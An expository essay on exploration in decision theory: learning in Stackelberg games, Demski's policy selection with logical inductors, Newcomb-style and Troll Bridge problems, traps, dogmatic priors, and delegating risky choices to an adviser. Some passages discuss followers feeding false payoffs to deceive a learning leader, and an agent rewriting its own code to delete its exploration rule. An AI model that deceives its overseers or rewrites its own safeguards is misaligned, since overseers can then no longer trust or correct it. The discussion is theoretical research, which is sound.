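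A leader who doesn't know the follower's payoffs can announce one strategy, observe the response and try another. Letchford, Conitzer and Munagala published the first algorithm for this in 2009. It searches for the boundaries where the follower's response changes by repeatedly halving the distance between two commitments that draw different responses. The hitchhiker could use this method on a driver with an unknown threshold of 95 percent. The driver would refuse offers of 50, 75, 87.5 and 93.75 percent, accept offers of about 96.9 and 95.3 percent, and refuse one of about 94.5 percent. After these seven offers, the hitchhiker would know the threshold to within a percentage point.

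This works where exploring in town failed, because each trial includes the driver's response to the whole commitment. It can be expensive, though. Five refused lifts cost the traveller $49,500, and paying 95.3 percent of the time instead of always saves less than $5 a trip, so the traveller would need more than 10,000 trips to recover the cost.

According to Bacchiocchi, Bollini and colleagues (2024), in *The Sample Complexity of Stackelberg Games*, the number of trials the 2009 algorithm requires can grow exponentially with the number of the leader's actions and with the precision of the payoffs. Peng and colleagues removed the exponential dependence on precision in 2019, but proved that the number of trials must still grow exponentially with either the leader's or the follower's number of actions. Their algorithm also assumed that a follower who was indifferent between two responses would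 pick whichever one the algorithm needed. Bacchiocchi and colleagues' method requires a similar number of trials without making that assumption.

All these methods assume that the follower believes the leader's announcement and chooses its best response for the current round. *Learning to Play Multi-Follower Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (2025) extends the approach to several followers but keeps this assumption. A follower might trust the leader's record more than its promises. *Calibrated Stackelberg Games* (2023) studies followers who respond to their own forecasts of the leader's strategy. The leader then learns how they respond to those forecasts, which only approximate the commitment it is trying out.

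A follower who cares about later rounds can also mislead the leader. For example, a driver whose detour costs $60 would profit from any traveller more than 60 percent reliable. But if the driver refuses every offer below 99 percent while the traveller is learning, the traveller will settle on 99 percent, and the driver will make $39 a trip instead of almost nothing. Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020), in *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games*, proved that in a range of learning settings, a follower can always find false payoffs to imitate that gain it nearly as much as the best possible deception would. *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer* (2023) considers a follower who doesn't know the leader's payoffs at first. It runs its own experiments to learn how to deceive, seeing which commitments the leader would choose against various invented payoffs. If the follower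 can make commitments too, both sides may want to be the leader, which gives each a reason to commit first.

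## Exploring early in logical time, where others can foresee it

When the players are programs, one can commit first without acting first by the clock. A predictor that works out an agent's policy on Monday can respond that day to a choice the agent won't make until Friday. Demski and others therefore speak of logical time, an informal ordering in which one computation is later than another if it depends on the other's result.

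Demski's chess player rejects a bishop move after imagining a game that ends in a loss. Nobody plays the imagined game on a board, but the real move depends on its outcome, so the real move is logically later. Similarly, any party that predicts another by working through its reasoning is logically later than that reasoning. Demski offers this as an aid to intuition, not a theory.

The ordering matters for exploration because an agent can make its random choices after a short computation. Suppose an agent runs its logical inductor for 20 stages and uses the final prices to decide when to explore. The inductor can't predict those exploration steps at stage 20, but a party that computes for much longer can rerun the 20 stages and work out when the agent will explore. The agent can then learn how others respond to its exploration.

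### From foreseeable actions to foreseeable policies

*Predictable Exploration* starts with a cruder idea, epsilon-exploration driven by a pseudorandom source so simple that everyone, including the agent, can foresee it. Demski found two faults in this. An agent that knows it is about to take the ten assigns probability zero to taking the five, so its estimate for the five again divides zero by zero. And in games, the agent learns the wrong thing even if its estimates are sound. In the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used earlier, a partner that foresees the agent's move defects either way, so the agent gets 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, and learns to defect. In matching pennies, it loses whether it foreseeably shows heads or tails, and it cannot learn from those losses that showing each side half the time would be better.

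To fix what the agent learns in games, Demski proposed exploring policies instead of actions. A policy could in principle be any function from everything the agent has computed to an action, but there are far too many such functions to consider. For a game in which both players move at once, Demski suggested using only functions from the agent's estimate of how likely its partner is to cooperate to its own probability of cooperating. One reader pointed out that an agent can predictably choose a policy whose actions are hard to predict, such as tossing a coin in matching pennies, and can choose policies that tie its action to its partner's in games where that helps.

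Demski's main example is NicerBot, which cooperates with a probability slightly higher than its estimate of its partner's. Say the margin is 5 percentage points and the estimate is accurate. If the partner cooperates with probability p, then for p up to 0.95 the partner's average payoff is

1 + 3p − p² + 0.05(4 − p),

which rises from 1.20 at p = 0 to 3.10 at p = 0.95. Beyond that point NicerBot is already cooperating every time, so further cooperation only costs the partner money, and its payoff falls to 3 at p = 1. A partner that foresees NicerBot therefore does best to cooperate 95 percent of the time. NicerBot then averages 2.85, much better than the 1 that mutual defection brings. An agent that occasionally explored being NicerBot, where its partner could see this coming, would discover that it pays.

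The margin gets cooperation started. Two agents that only matched each other's probability could both stay at zero forever. With the margin, each aims 5 percentage points above the other until both reach 100 percent.

NicerBot relies on a partner that responds to policies, and many agents don't. Garrabrant had found that an evidential agent built on a logical inductor defects even against an agent of similar power trying to imitate it, because the evidential agent's random defections are uncorrelated with the imitator's actions. Such an agent treats NicerBot's rate of cooperation as fixed and defects to raise its own utility. NicerBot then averages 0.95, a little less than if it had always defected.

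Demski worried more about a shrewder partner that deliberately defects against NicerBot to get a more generous policy. If the partner cooperates only when the agent explores a margin of 40 points, the agent will find that this policy earns it 1.80, since the partner then cooperates 60 percent of the time. That beats 1, so the agent learns to be generous and the partner collects 3.80. A reader replied that NicerBot can't be exploited in any strong sense, because it hardly ever cooperates with a defector. That is true when NicerBot's margin is small and fixed, but the reply doesn't address the shrewd partner's exploitation of the learning process that sets the margin.

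### The policy-selection algorithm

An agent still loses its estimates when it can foresee its own exploration. Demski's answer was to have an early stage of the inductor explore and a later stage carry out the result. *Predictable Exploration* sketched the idea, and *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) turned it into an algorithm. The agent handles the nth decision problem in a series as follows.

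1. It runs its logical inductor to an early stage m = f(n), where f is a slowly growing function such as log(n).
2. Using the prices at stage m, it estimates the expected utility of each policy in a limited set, given that it selects that policy.
3. It selects the policy with the highest estimate or, on an exploration step, a policy at random. These steps are pseudorandom relative to the market at stage m.
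4. It runs the inductor on to stage n.
5. It feeds the prices from stage n into the selected policy and takes the action that comes out.

With logarithms to base 2, the problem numbered 2^20, just over a million, gets 20 stages of early thought and a million of later thought. In symbols, the choice in the third step, when the agent isn't exploring, is

best = argmax over p of E_m[U(x) | f(x) = m and policy(x) = p].

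The formula uses x instead of n because the market at stage 20 may not yet have prices for statements that mention a number as large as a million. The market estimates how a policy would do in some unspecified problem x whose early stage is 20. The policy runs later and can look up the real n.

The set of policies has to grow with n, or the best one might never be in it. But if it grows too fast, most of the estimates will be poor, and the policy with the highest estimate will usually be one that the market has overrated. Demski argued that slow growth prevents this, because a trader could then profit by betting against all the top-rated policies together until their prices came down. Demski thought some rate of growth would probably work but didn't calculate one.

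A policy can be any program that reads the later prices. One such policy is "take whichever action looks best at stage n", so an early stage with little information can leave the whole decision to later computation. The early stage can also select a policy that ignores certain later findings, which is how the algorithm handles problems that seem to require updatelessness.

### A predictor weaker than the agent

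Agent Simulates Predictor is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor is weaker than the agent. In Demski's version, the agent can run its inductor to stage n, but the predictor can run one only to an earlier stage g(n). For example, the agent might reach stage one million and the predictor stage 1,000. The agent then knows what the predictor concluded, and so whether the opaque box is full. Either way, taking both boxes brings $1,000 more. The predictor doesn't have time to work out the agent's exploration steps, but it can learn the agent's habit of taking both boxes, so it leaves the opaque box empty and the agent gets $1,000.

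If the agent instead selects its policy at stage 20, the predictor can rerun those 20 stages and see which policy the agent will follow, even when exploration picked it. "Take only the opaque box, whatever stage n reveals" earns $1 million each time the agent explores it, and "take both" earns $1,000, so the agent learns to one-box. This requires f(n) to be small enough, compared with g(n), for the predictor to simulate the selection. If the agent selected its policy at stage 10,000, the predictor couldn't foresee the exploratory picks, and the agent would learn to take both boxes, as before.

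If the predictor fills the box whenever it thinks one-boxing is at least 95 percent likely, the agent can learn to exploit that tolerance, as Bob did with his robot. One-boxing exactly 95 percent of the time and two-boxing the rest averages $1,000,050. If the predictor instead puts in an amount proportional to its confidence that the agent will one-box, the agent does best by always one-boxing.

A logical inductor run for 20 stages can rely on a 1,000-stage computation that it cannot check, because it learns from earlier problems that the stronger predictor tends to be right. This is harder for agents that decide by searching for proofs. A commenter on *Predictable Exploration* imagines an Omega that fills the box if it can prove that the agent will one-box. Omega's proofs use the standard axioms of arithmetic plus the assumption that those axioms are consistent, while the agent uses only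 the standard axioms. The agent would have to decide early enough for Omega to prove what it does, but late enough to have verified that Omega's proofs can be trusted. The commenter thinks it very unlikely that any moment meets both requirements, but expects that there is a suitable window for a logical inductor.

### A coin made of mathematics

Suppose that Omega's "coin" in counterfactual mugging is a distant digit of π, with even counting as heads and odd as tails. The digit's value is fixed, but an early stage of the inductor hasn't computed it and assigns about 50% probability to its being even. An agent can choose before the toss in the sense that it can choose at this early stage.

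At that stage the policy of paying is worth $4,950, as with an ordinary coin. Over a series of muggings with different digits, the agent also learns to pay by exploring, because it picks a policy at the early stage, before it knows the digit, and Omega can rerun that stage to see which one it picked. When the agent later computes that the digit is odd, it hands over the $100, as its policy requires.

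Demski requires that the coin be too hard for the market to compute at stage f(n). The early stage can still have some evidence about the outcome. If it gives heads a probability h, paying is worth more than refusing when 10,000h > 100(1 − h), that is, when h is above about 1 percent. A stage with strong but inconclusive evidence of tails should therefore still select the policy of paying. Once it has computed the digit, h is zero and it selects refusal.

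A slower-growing f covers easier coins, but it also makes the agent choose with less accurate beliefs, which Demski regards as unavoidable. To pay when the coin is an easy piece of arithmetic, such as whether 7 × 8 is even, an agent must choose at a stage when it still takes seriously the possibility that 56 is odd. At that stage, its beliefs about everything else are equally strange.

Policy selection doesn't always favor paying. In XOR blackmail, a predictor sends the agent a letter demanding $1,000 only if exactly one of two things is true: a rare disaster is about to strike the agent, or the agent will pay on getting the letter. An evidential agent that has received the letter pays, because paying would mean there is no disaster. An early stage instead selects a policy of refusing, because it sees that its choice of policy doesn't affect how often disasters happen. If they happen 1 percent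 of the time, an agent that pays gets the letter in the other 99 percent of cases and loses an average of $990, while one that refuses loses nothing beyond the disasters.

In another of Demski's examples, there may be no choice of f that is early enough. A creator builds an agent to plant flowers but gives it other goals, and runs it only after checking that its code will predictably plant them. The agent dislikes planting but would rather plant than never exist. An early stage that doesn't yet know whether it exists would choose to plant. But if the designers gave the inductor axioms about the agent itself, or let it receive sense data from the start, the inductor might be able to infer that the agent exists before it can reason about anything else.

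### How early is early enough

Both conditions depend on what the inductor has learned by stage f(n), and nobody has a principled way to choose f. If f is too small, the policy comes from a market that has hardly begun to learn, and almost nothing is guaranteed about a logical inductor's early prices. If f is too large, the market's prices already reflect the digit or the predictor's forecast. Demski called the method "just a dirty trick" for this reason, while noting that no other trick known at the time solved so many problems. A slow-growing f also greatly delays learning. With f(n) = log₂(n), the early stage reaches 20 at about the millionth problem and 40 only at about the trillionth.

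In the comments, Stuart Armstrong asked whether the agent could look for muggings at the beginning and decide what to do as soon as it found one. Demski answered that the agent doesn't know enough in its first stages to recognize a mugging. Armstrong also suggested having the agent commit to ignoring the coin. Demski accepted this for the mugging but doubted that an agent could sort all information into what to ignore and what to use, because it often needs a policy for how to respond to the information.

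Years later, Richard Ngo proposed another layer, in which stage f(f(n)) decides how stage f(n) should choose the policy. If f is a logarithm, a market that had run for about four stages would make the first choice in the millionth problem. Martín Soto replied that extra layers protect better against learning too much but also give a sillier selector more control. Soto thought the problem had no general solution, because an agent can know in advance which facts to ignore only if it has already thought about them or was lucky with its prior.

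Demski agreed that some human judgement is needed. An AI that ignored too much could give up control to beings that people don't believe exist, much like the agent that refuses Omega for the sake of Lizard World, while one that took too much into account could miss chances to cooperate with distant agents that reason as it does. Such judgements might work well enough for the problems an agent meets, even though nobody can prove that they work in general.

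Paul Christiano asked how policy selection differed from UDT 2, a proposed successor to UDT 1.1 that treats policies as programs and decides for itself how long to think before choosing one. Demski replied that policy selection is precisely defined, while UDT 2 is not, and that policy selection is only mostly updateless, to a degree set by f. A drawback of fixing f is that the agent can't keep thinking about which policy it should have. A cleverly chosen policy could examine what rival policies would do and copy them, but nothing guarantees that the early stage will select such a policy. Demski also believed that, whatever f is, policy selection fails in Troll Bridge, a problem in which a troll punishes exploration.

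### What the later stage knows

Exploring early gives the agent sound estimates at the early stage, but the agent can later find out whether it explored. This does no harm if the policy is simply "one-box". If the policy instead leaves the decision to stage n, the agent may know by then which action it will take. The alternatives then have probability zero, so the agent lacks sound estimates for them at the late stage.

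In 2018, the forum author Nisan designed a test environment to isolate this difficulty. It replaces the inductor's early stage with a prior that correctly describes the agent's own behaviour, and it replaces the results of further computation with an observation, which includes whether exploration will occur. The agent reports the utility it expects from each action. The environment then takes the action with the highest reported value, except on a small fraction of occasions, when it takes a random one. Nisan judges the agent by the utility it gets and by the accuracy of its report about the action taken, since nobody can check its reports about the other actions.

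Suppose a coin toss decides which of two boxes holds $10. The agent's observation reveals which box has the money and whether exploration is about to happen. An agent that ignores the observation can still form sensible estimates from its prior, because the chance of exploration gives every action some probability under that prior. But it values each box at $5 and earns only $5 on average.

An agent that updates fully on the observation may do worse. Suppose it habitually opens the right-hand box when told "the money is on the left, and there will be no exploration". Given that observation, the probability of opening the left-hand box is zero, so the agent can report any value for it, even a negative one. It reports that the right-hand box is worth nothing. The environment opens the right-hand box, and the agent's report proves perfectly accurate, as it did for the agent that always took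 the five-dollar bill. On exploration steps, the environment sometimes opens the left-hand box and the agent gets $10, but the agent associates this result with a different observation.

The agent should use the information about the money and ignore the information about exploration. In a follow-up, Nisan showed how it could do this when the observation encodes only those two things, in a code the agent doesn't know. The agent can tell from its prior which observations mean exploration. It considers every way of decoding the rest and adopts the one with the highest expected utility under the prior, so in effect it chooses how to estimate in advance, as a policy. It then updates only on the decoded state of the world, and given that state, every action still has some probability.

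Nisan proved that this agent gets as much utility as the exploration allows. On ordinary steps, its estimate for the chosen action is off by less than 4√ε times the largest possible utility, with probability at least 1 − √ε. If ε is 0.0001, the error is under 4 percent of the maximum with probability at least 99 percent. The proof assumes that exploration is independent of the state of the world and that the observation splits cleanly into a part about each. A logical inductor's later prices don't split this way, and Nisan left that case for future work. The agent also doesn't pay in counterfactual mugging, because it still updates on the state of the world.

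### The race to decide first

Policy selection works when an agent faces predictors because they respond to the agent's choice. If two agents both select policies early, at most one can have the other respond to its choice. In 2019 Demski argued that this is a flaw in updatelessness as a way of dealing with other agents. An updateless agent wants to settle its policy before the others do, so that they have to adapt to it, but it also wants to understand how they will adapt. When two such agents meet, each has a reason to choose earlier than the other, and so with less knowledge.

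Chicken shows what can go wrong. Say that driving straight earns 5 against a driver who swerves and −20 in a crash, and that swerving earns 1 against a driver who goes straight. An early-choosing agent expects to meet ordinary drivers, who foresee its policy and respond to it, 95 percent of the time. The other 5 percent are drivers who have committed to going straight. Going straight is then worth

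0.95 × 5 − 0.05 × 20 = 3.75,

against 1 for swerving, since in that case everyone else goes straight. So the agent commits to going straight, and it would do so as long as it thought committed drivers made up less than 16 percent of the total. Two agents with this prior crash, although each chose the policy its prior rated best. By the time either has computed enough to recognize the other, the policy is already fixed.

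A subtler policy could make exceptions for other committed drivers, but it would be harder to choose. If each player has two actions, a player has four ways of responding to its opponent's action, 16 ways of responding to those four policies, and 65,536 ways of responding to those 16. An agent racing to commit has less time to consider these growing sets of options. Demski also pointed out that agents usually learn to predict one another from real or imagined experience, and that an agent that chooses before learning anything gives up this way of predicting others.

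Soto used this argument in *Updatelessness Doesn't Solve Most Problems* (2024) to dispute the common assumption that superintelligent agents would avoid such conflicts simply by being updateless. Eliezer Yudkowsky objected in the comments that an updateless agent can safely learn anything, because it will still respond as its earlier self would have wanted. In his view, ignorance could be worthwhile only if another agent specifically punished learning, and that agent would also lose something by punishing it.

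Soto agreed that an updateless agent can learn freely, and said the hard part is deciding which of its actions should depend on what it learns. A driver that swerves on learning that the other is committed avoids crashes, but it also rewards others for committing. Whether this policy is worthwhile depends on whom the driver expects to meet, so agents with different priors will settle on incompatible policies. Yudkowsky's point shows that an updateless agent need not refuse information, but the two drivers may still have different priors.

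Greater intelligence may not make cooperation easier either. Soto noted that beating a human at Go gets easier as a player improves, but beating a copy of oneself doesn't. Better reasoners can find better ways to cooperate, but also better ways to get a larger share. Which ability grows faster is an open question, so Soto's comparison shows only that one can't take cooperation for granted.

Another commenter proposed an agent that is updateless about what it observes but updates on everything it computes. It would never gain by thinking less, so it would have no reason to join a race to decide early. It would pay Omega after an ordinary coin toss but refuse if a digit of π replaced the coin. It would also two-box in Agent Simulates Predictor, because it computes the predictor's forecast. The commenter was willing to accept some losses of this kind, because they expected muggings with logical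 coins to be rare and thought an agent could sometimes make up for the losses with outside commitments.

Soto doubted that the line between observing and computing is sharp, but Soto's stronger objection was that other agents might not respect it. An agent that always updates on its computations will work out that its opponent has committed to going straight, and swerve, which makes it a good target for anyone willing to commit early. Bargaining between agents can have the same structure, so the losses might be more common than the rarity of logical muggings suggests. The commenter saw no realistic case of bargaining in which being updateless about logic helps rather than leading to terrible decisions. The two positions differ mainly over how many early committers an agent should expect to face.

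A comment on *Who's Afraid of Acausal Trades?* (2026), a post about deals between parties that can't communicate, suggests a different use for later computation. It argues that updateless policy selection makes good use of existing coordination, such as that between copies of one agent, but can't create it between strangers. Strangers could coordinate by each agreeing to be guided by a shared computation, which the comment calls a contract. They would decide whether to sign according to their values, before knowing which policy the contract will give them. The contract would then compute one policy for all the signers, based on who has signed. In Chicken, it could use a digit of π to decide which driver swerves.

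By signing, the agent lets a logically later computation influence its policy, which is the kind of updating a strictly updateless agent tries to avoid. The comment is only a sketch, and the drivers would still need to agree on the same contract. Each would benefit from a contract that always required the other to swerve, so each would have a reason to propose its own version first.

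## When exploring is dangerous or punished

Policy selection lets others foresee an agent's experiments, but it doesn't make the experiments safe. The agents described so far lost money or a partner's trust when they explored, and most could recover. But an agent that keeps trying every action will eventually try any that lead into a trap, an outcome that permanently removes the chance of doing well.

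### Staying alive and learning enough

Suppose one of the agent's actions is fatal. From round 2 onwards, the agent tries it on round n with probability 1/n, independently of the other rounds. Its chance of surviving to the end of round N is

1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × (N − 1)/N = 1/N.

So it has a one in a thousand chance of surviving 1,000 rounds, and no chance of surviving forever, even though it explores less and less.

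If the agent explores with probability 1/n² instead, its chance of survival is (N + 1)/(2N), which falls towards one half. Half of these agents live forever, but only because they never try the action. If the action were harmless and valuable, half of the agents would never find out. On average, an agent would try it about 0.64 times in an endless life.

No other schedule of independent random trials avoids this dilemma. The agent has some chance of surviving forever only if its exploration probabilities have a finite sum, and then it explores each action only finitely often. A grim-trigger partner is also a trap. If the agent explores defection at rate 1/n, the chance that the partner is still cooperating after round N is also 1/N.

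In some environments, no learning method, random or not, can reliably avoid traps. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, describes two possible worlds. In one, action *a* pays 1 every round, but taking action *b* even once means getting 0 forever. In the other, the two actions are swapped. The agent must choose its first action with no evidence about which world it is in. Over 1,000 rounds, either choice loses the full 1,000 in one of the two worlds.

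Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved a more general result in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in any computable environment, it eventually acts as well as anyone could from its current position. (An agent stuck in a trap meets this standard, since it has no better option.) To be sure of meeting it in every environment, an agent must keep trying everything. They proved that, unless some course of action brings nearly perfect rewards forever, every event either happens to such an agent or becomes inaccessible to it. The agent is therefore either destroyed or becomes unable to bring about its own destruction. They call the second outcome incapacitation, because an agent in the real world would have to lose a great many abilities before it could no longer harm itself.

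### What density-zero exploration fixes

The forum post *density zero exploration* presents Garrabrant's idea for exploring less and less often without ever stopping. It targets the rich trader in the 5-and-10 problem, who keeps the agent from taking a good action by betting that it would turn out badly. If the agent explores with probability 2^−n on day n, it explores so rarely in total that the trader can afford its losses. If the agent always explores at 1 percent, the trader eventually goes bankrupt, but the agent keeps making random choices 1 percent of the time. A rate of 1/n falls to zero while its sum grows without limit, so it bankrupts the trader and harms the agent less and less over time.

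The trader can get around this by betting only on certain days. Suppose the important decisions fall on days 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. The exploration rates on those days (1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on) add up to only 1, so the trader can again afford its losses. Garrabrant's solution gives a separate share of exploration to every set of days that an efficient program can pick out. If a set has weight p, the agent explores with probability at least p/k on the kth day in the set. For example, if the powers of two have a weight of 0.1, the agent explores on day 1,024, the tenth in the set, with probability at least 1 percent instead of about 0.1 percent. The weights of all the sets add up to 1, and the total exploration rate still falls to zero.

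This makes the agent's behaviour optimal in the long run if actions have only short-term effects. It doesn't help with traps, as the post acknowledges, because the method requires infinite exploration, and an agent must never take an action that destroys all value.

A falling exploration rate also satisfies some of the partners described earlier. A driver who requires 95 percent reliability will accept a traveller whose chance of refusing to pay has dropped below 5 percent, but a driver who requires certainty will not accept any chance of refusal. A lower rate also does not correct what the traveller learns by refusing to pay in town.

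### Would an agent keep its exploration step?

In *Musings on Exploration* (2018), the forum author Diffractor gave examples of actions that no agent should try at random, including launching a nuclear arsenal and overwriting its own source code with random bits. Diffractor also argued that an agent able to rewrite its own code would delete the rule that makes it explore, because by the agent's own probabilities, always taking the best action has a higher expected value than sometimes taking a random one.

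The comparison is right, but it doesn't show that exploration is useless. Every agent rates its favourite action above a random one, even the agent that wrongly believes the ten-dollar bill is worth nothing.

Demski replied in the comments that an agent would keep its exploration step if the step was useful and the agent could recognize this. The 5-and-10 problem shows how it might recognize this. Suppose an agent expects to face many long-running problems of this kind, and exploring makes it take the wrong bill 1 percent of the time. When its initial belief is right, exploring costs it 5 cents a round. When the belief is wrong, exploring raises its income from $5 to nearly $9.95 a round, once it has found the mistake. Exploring is worthwhile if more than 1 percent of its initial beliefs are wrong. An agent can accept that this many are wrong while still trusting each one. But if a few of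 the problems contain fatal actions, then over a long enough life the agent loses more by exploring than it gains.

Demski's main example was the chicken rule, which some proof-searching agents use in place of random exploration. If such an agent proves that it won't take some action, it takes that action at once. As long as its logic is consistent, it never finds such a proof, so the rule never triggers. But without the rule, the agent could prove that it won't take the ten, and from that it could prove anything about what taking the ten would bring. An agent that deleted the rule would gain nothing and would lose its ability to reason about alternatives. Demski compared keeping the rule to one-boxing in a transparent version of Newcomb's problem, because what the agent would do in a case that never arises affects how well it does in the case that does.

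Random exploration differs in that it actually happens, and it can be fatal. Demski described the two as closely analogous given what was then known, but added that a better theory might separate them, partly because Sam Eisenstat had observed that Löb's theorem no longer holds if "provable" is replaced by "at least 95 percent probable".

### Troll Bridge

In Troll Bridge, the agent is punished for exploring. It gets 10 for crossing a bridge safely and 0 for staying on its own side. A troll blows up the bridge, for a payoff of −10, exactly when the agent crosses because of its exploration rule. An agent that crosses because it decided to is safe. The forum post *Troll Bridge* attributes most of the results about this problem to Eisenstat.

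An agent that starts out believing the bridge is dangerous will cross only when it explores, and the troll will confirm that belief every time. A logical inductor has a worse problem, because it will eventually stop crossing even if it starts with the right belief.

The argument uses Löb's theorem, which turns a proof that a sentence is true if it is provable into a proof of the sentence itself. In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, Demski applied it to an agent that chooses its policy at an early stage of its inductor. Let S be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets −10".

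1. Suppose the early stage has found a proof of S.
2. Suppose the agent nevertheless crosses.
3. The early stage's prices respect proofs, so it values crossing at about −10 and staying at 0. It would not have chosen to cross, so the exploration rule must have picked crossing.
4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
5. So if S is provable, S is true. The agent can follow this reasoning too, so by Löb's theorem it can prove S.

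Once the early stage has the proof, it assigns crossing a value of −10, even if the agent has already crossed safely a million times and earned 10 each time. From then on, the agent crosses only when it explores, so its new experience is consistent with the proof.

A smaller f makes the agent choose its policy earlier, but this only delays the point at which it stops crossing. If f(n) is log₂(n) and the proof takes 50 stages to find, the agent stops at about the quadrillionth bridge. In counterfactual mugging, a slow-growing f can permanently keep the result of a hard enough coin out of the early stage. With the bridges, the proof is the same for every large n, so any f that keeps growing eventually reaches the stage where the proof is found.

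Demski offered this as a sketch and had not checked it in detail. The ordinary form of Löb's theorem concerns proofs of any length, while an early stage has found only finitely many. Versions of the theorem for limited searches hold only when the limit is large enough, so a full proof would have to show that the early stage can detect when its limit is large enough.

The agent would refuse to cross however small the penalty for the explosion. Even if the penalty were only a millionth of a point, the agent would be certain that crossing would set off the explosion, so staying would be slightly better. An agent that was merely uncertain about its own reasoning should accept such a small risk for a gain of 10.

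### Is the troll unfair?

Diffractor opposed exploration steps but thought Troll Bridge was a poor argument against them. Random trials help an agent learn what its actions cause, and the troll punishes those trials. A similar troll could defeat most other ways of learning. For example, if an agent adds a bonus to the value of poorly understood actions, the troll can blow up the bridge whenever the bonus for crossing is large. Diffractor suspected that people would also fail if the troll punished them for thinking, "I feel like doing something unusual".

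This defence works well for reinforcement learners that don't reason about proofs. If a learner initially expects crossing to be good, it crosses, gets 10 and keeps crossing. If it initially expects crossing to be bad, it crosses only when it explores, and gets −10 each time. It responds reasonably to that evidence, so *Troll Bridge* treats such learners as outside the problem's main point.

The defence is weaker for the logical inductor. It already has a correct belief and a long record of safe crossings, and it abandons both because of an argument about itself. The problem is also solvable, because an agent that decides to cross every time always gets 10.

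It can also make sense to punish experiments, as it did for the programs that shared a list of random numbers. An agent may have to deal with partners that do this, though they are unlikely to blow up a bridge.

In the comments on *Troll Bridge*, one reader defended the reasoning of the version of the agent that acts only on proofs. This agent would cross only if it had proved that crossing was good. That would amount to proving its own logic consistent, which Gödel showed a consistent system of this kind cannot do. If it found itself crossing, it would therefore be right to conclude that something had gone wrong. The post's author largely accepted this argument for the proof-based version, but not for an agent that uses probabilities, which could cross as a calculated risk.

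The author compared the mistake to one a chess player might make. The player sees that putting the queen in danger would force checkmate in four moves. But the player reasons that only bad players endanger their queen, and that a bad player would bungle the checkmate, so the move must be bad. The player rejects the move because making it would be evidence of being a bad player, and it would be evidence of that only because good players reject it. After some discussion, the author granted that a move can be real evidence of poor play to come, but still objected to using that evidence when the move looked bad for no other reason.

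To cross the bridge, an agent needs a way to value an action without automatically following every proof about what happens if it takes that action. Dropping the chicken rule or exploration altogether isn't enough, because that brings back the false proofs of the 5-and-10 problem. Demski thought it somewhat plausible that an agent could rely on the chicken rule in general but decide not to use it when a troll was watching.

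### Exploring for information

Diffractor's alternative was to explore only when the agent expects the information to be worth the risk. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, works this way. It considers every computable environment, gives more weight to simpler ones, and follows the policy with the highest expected total reward. It has no separate exploration rule, so it tries something new only when doing so raises its expected total reward.

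Take an agent that can earn $5 a day safely for T more days, or try an unknown option. It thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the option pays $10 a day, an 89 percent chance that it pays nothing but does no harm, and a 1 percent chance that it ends all income forever. Trying it once changes the agent's expected income by

0.10 × 5T − 0.89 × 5 − 0.01 × 5T = 0.45T − 4.45 dollars.

The trial is worthwhile if at least ten days remain. If the option were as likely to be fatal as to be good, no number of days would justify trying it. Epsilon-exploration would make the agent try the option in either case.

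The calculation requires an agent that cares about later rounds. The agents that Garrabrant and Demski built on logical inductors count only the current round's utility, so they give no weight to the future benefits of learning or the lasting harm of a trap. Diffractor concluded that this setting was the wrong one for studying exploration.

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) constructed a "dogmatic prior" that makes AIXI follow an arbitrary policy because it expects departing from it to be worse. The prior gives a large weight to a "hell" environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy, but gives a reward of 0 forever once it departs, where rewards range from 0 to 1. Since hell and the normal environments look the same until then, following the policy gives the agent no evidence against hell.

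For any small number ε (here a level of reward, not an exploration rate), the construction can make the agent's belief in hell equal to 1/(1 + ε). If ε is 0.05, this belief is about 95 percent, and departing from the policy is worth at most 0.048, even if the agent expects perfect rewards in every case other than hell. The agent keeps following the policy as long as it expects the policy to yield more than 0.05, so it may get 0.06 forever when it could have had 1. Like Demski's agent that refuses Omega for the sake of Lizard World, it has a prior that its evidence never corrects.

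Hutter's definition does not exclude such priors. AIXI measures simplicity by program length, which depends on the programming language, and the language can be chosen to make hell simple. Leike and Hutter note that adding an exploration component would alleviate the problem. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recommends the same kind of remedy and gives Thompson sampling as an example. A Thompson sampler picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by how probable it considers each one, and acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true. With the dogmatic prior above, it would act on a hypothesis other than the constructed hell about once in 21 periods, and could find out that hell wasn't real. But if hell was real, the agent would end up there. Cohen and colleagues apply their result about destruction and incapacitation to Thompson sampling, among other methods.

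Diffractor expected false traps to be a minor problem in practice. A law of physics that applied to only one action would make a hypothesis more complicated, and there is usually other evidence of real dangers, as small nuclear tests provide for large ones. A commenter replied that some fairly simple hypotheses predict well until a critical moment and then mislead the agent, so no earlier evidence would show that they are wrong.

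The same commenter questioned whether avoiding all traps is a meaningful goal. Suppose action A leads to heaven with probability 70 percent and otherwise to hell, while action B leads to each with probability 50 percent. If chance decides the outcome, A is the better bet. If hidden facts already determine the outcome, some possible worlds contain a trap, but the agent's probabilities and best action are the same. On this view, an agent can reasonably aim to do as well as its designers' knowledge allows, but not to survive in every world they can imagine.

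### Asking an adviser

An agent can also get the missing knowledge from someone who already has it. In Kosoy's method, the agent can hand any decision to an adviser and watch what the adviser does. The agent plans by Thompson sampling. Before acting, it checks whether the adviser might take the same action under every hypothesis that is still plausible. If so, the action is safe and the agent takes it. If not, the agent lets the adviser choose. In the example with two worlds, a single delegation is enough, because the adviser takes the safe action and the agent learns from this which world it is in.

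Kosoy's guarantee requires an adviser that never enters a trap and has at least a small chance of taking the best long-term action, but the adviser needn't be good otherwise. If the agent's planning horizon becomes 16 times as long, the bound on its total losses grows only eightfold, and the number of times it needs help roughly doubles. The proof covers finite sets of hypotheses, states and actions.

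Cohen and colleagues designed a similar agent called Mentee, which lets a mentor take over more often when it expects to learn more from doing so. In the long run, Mentee performs at least as well as the mentor and almost never needs help. This guarantee is weaker than asymptotic optimality, but Mentee can meet it without trying everything itself.

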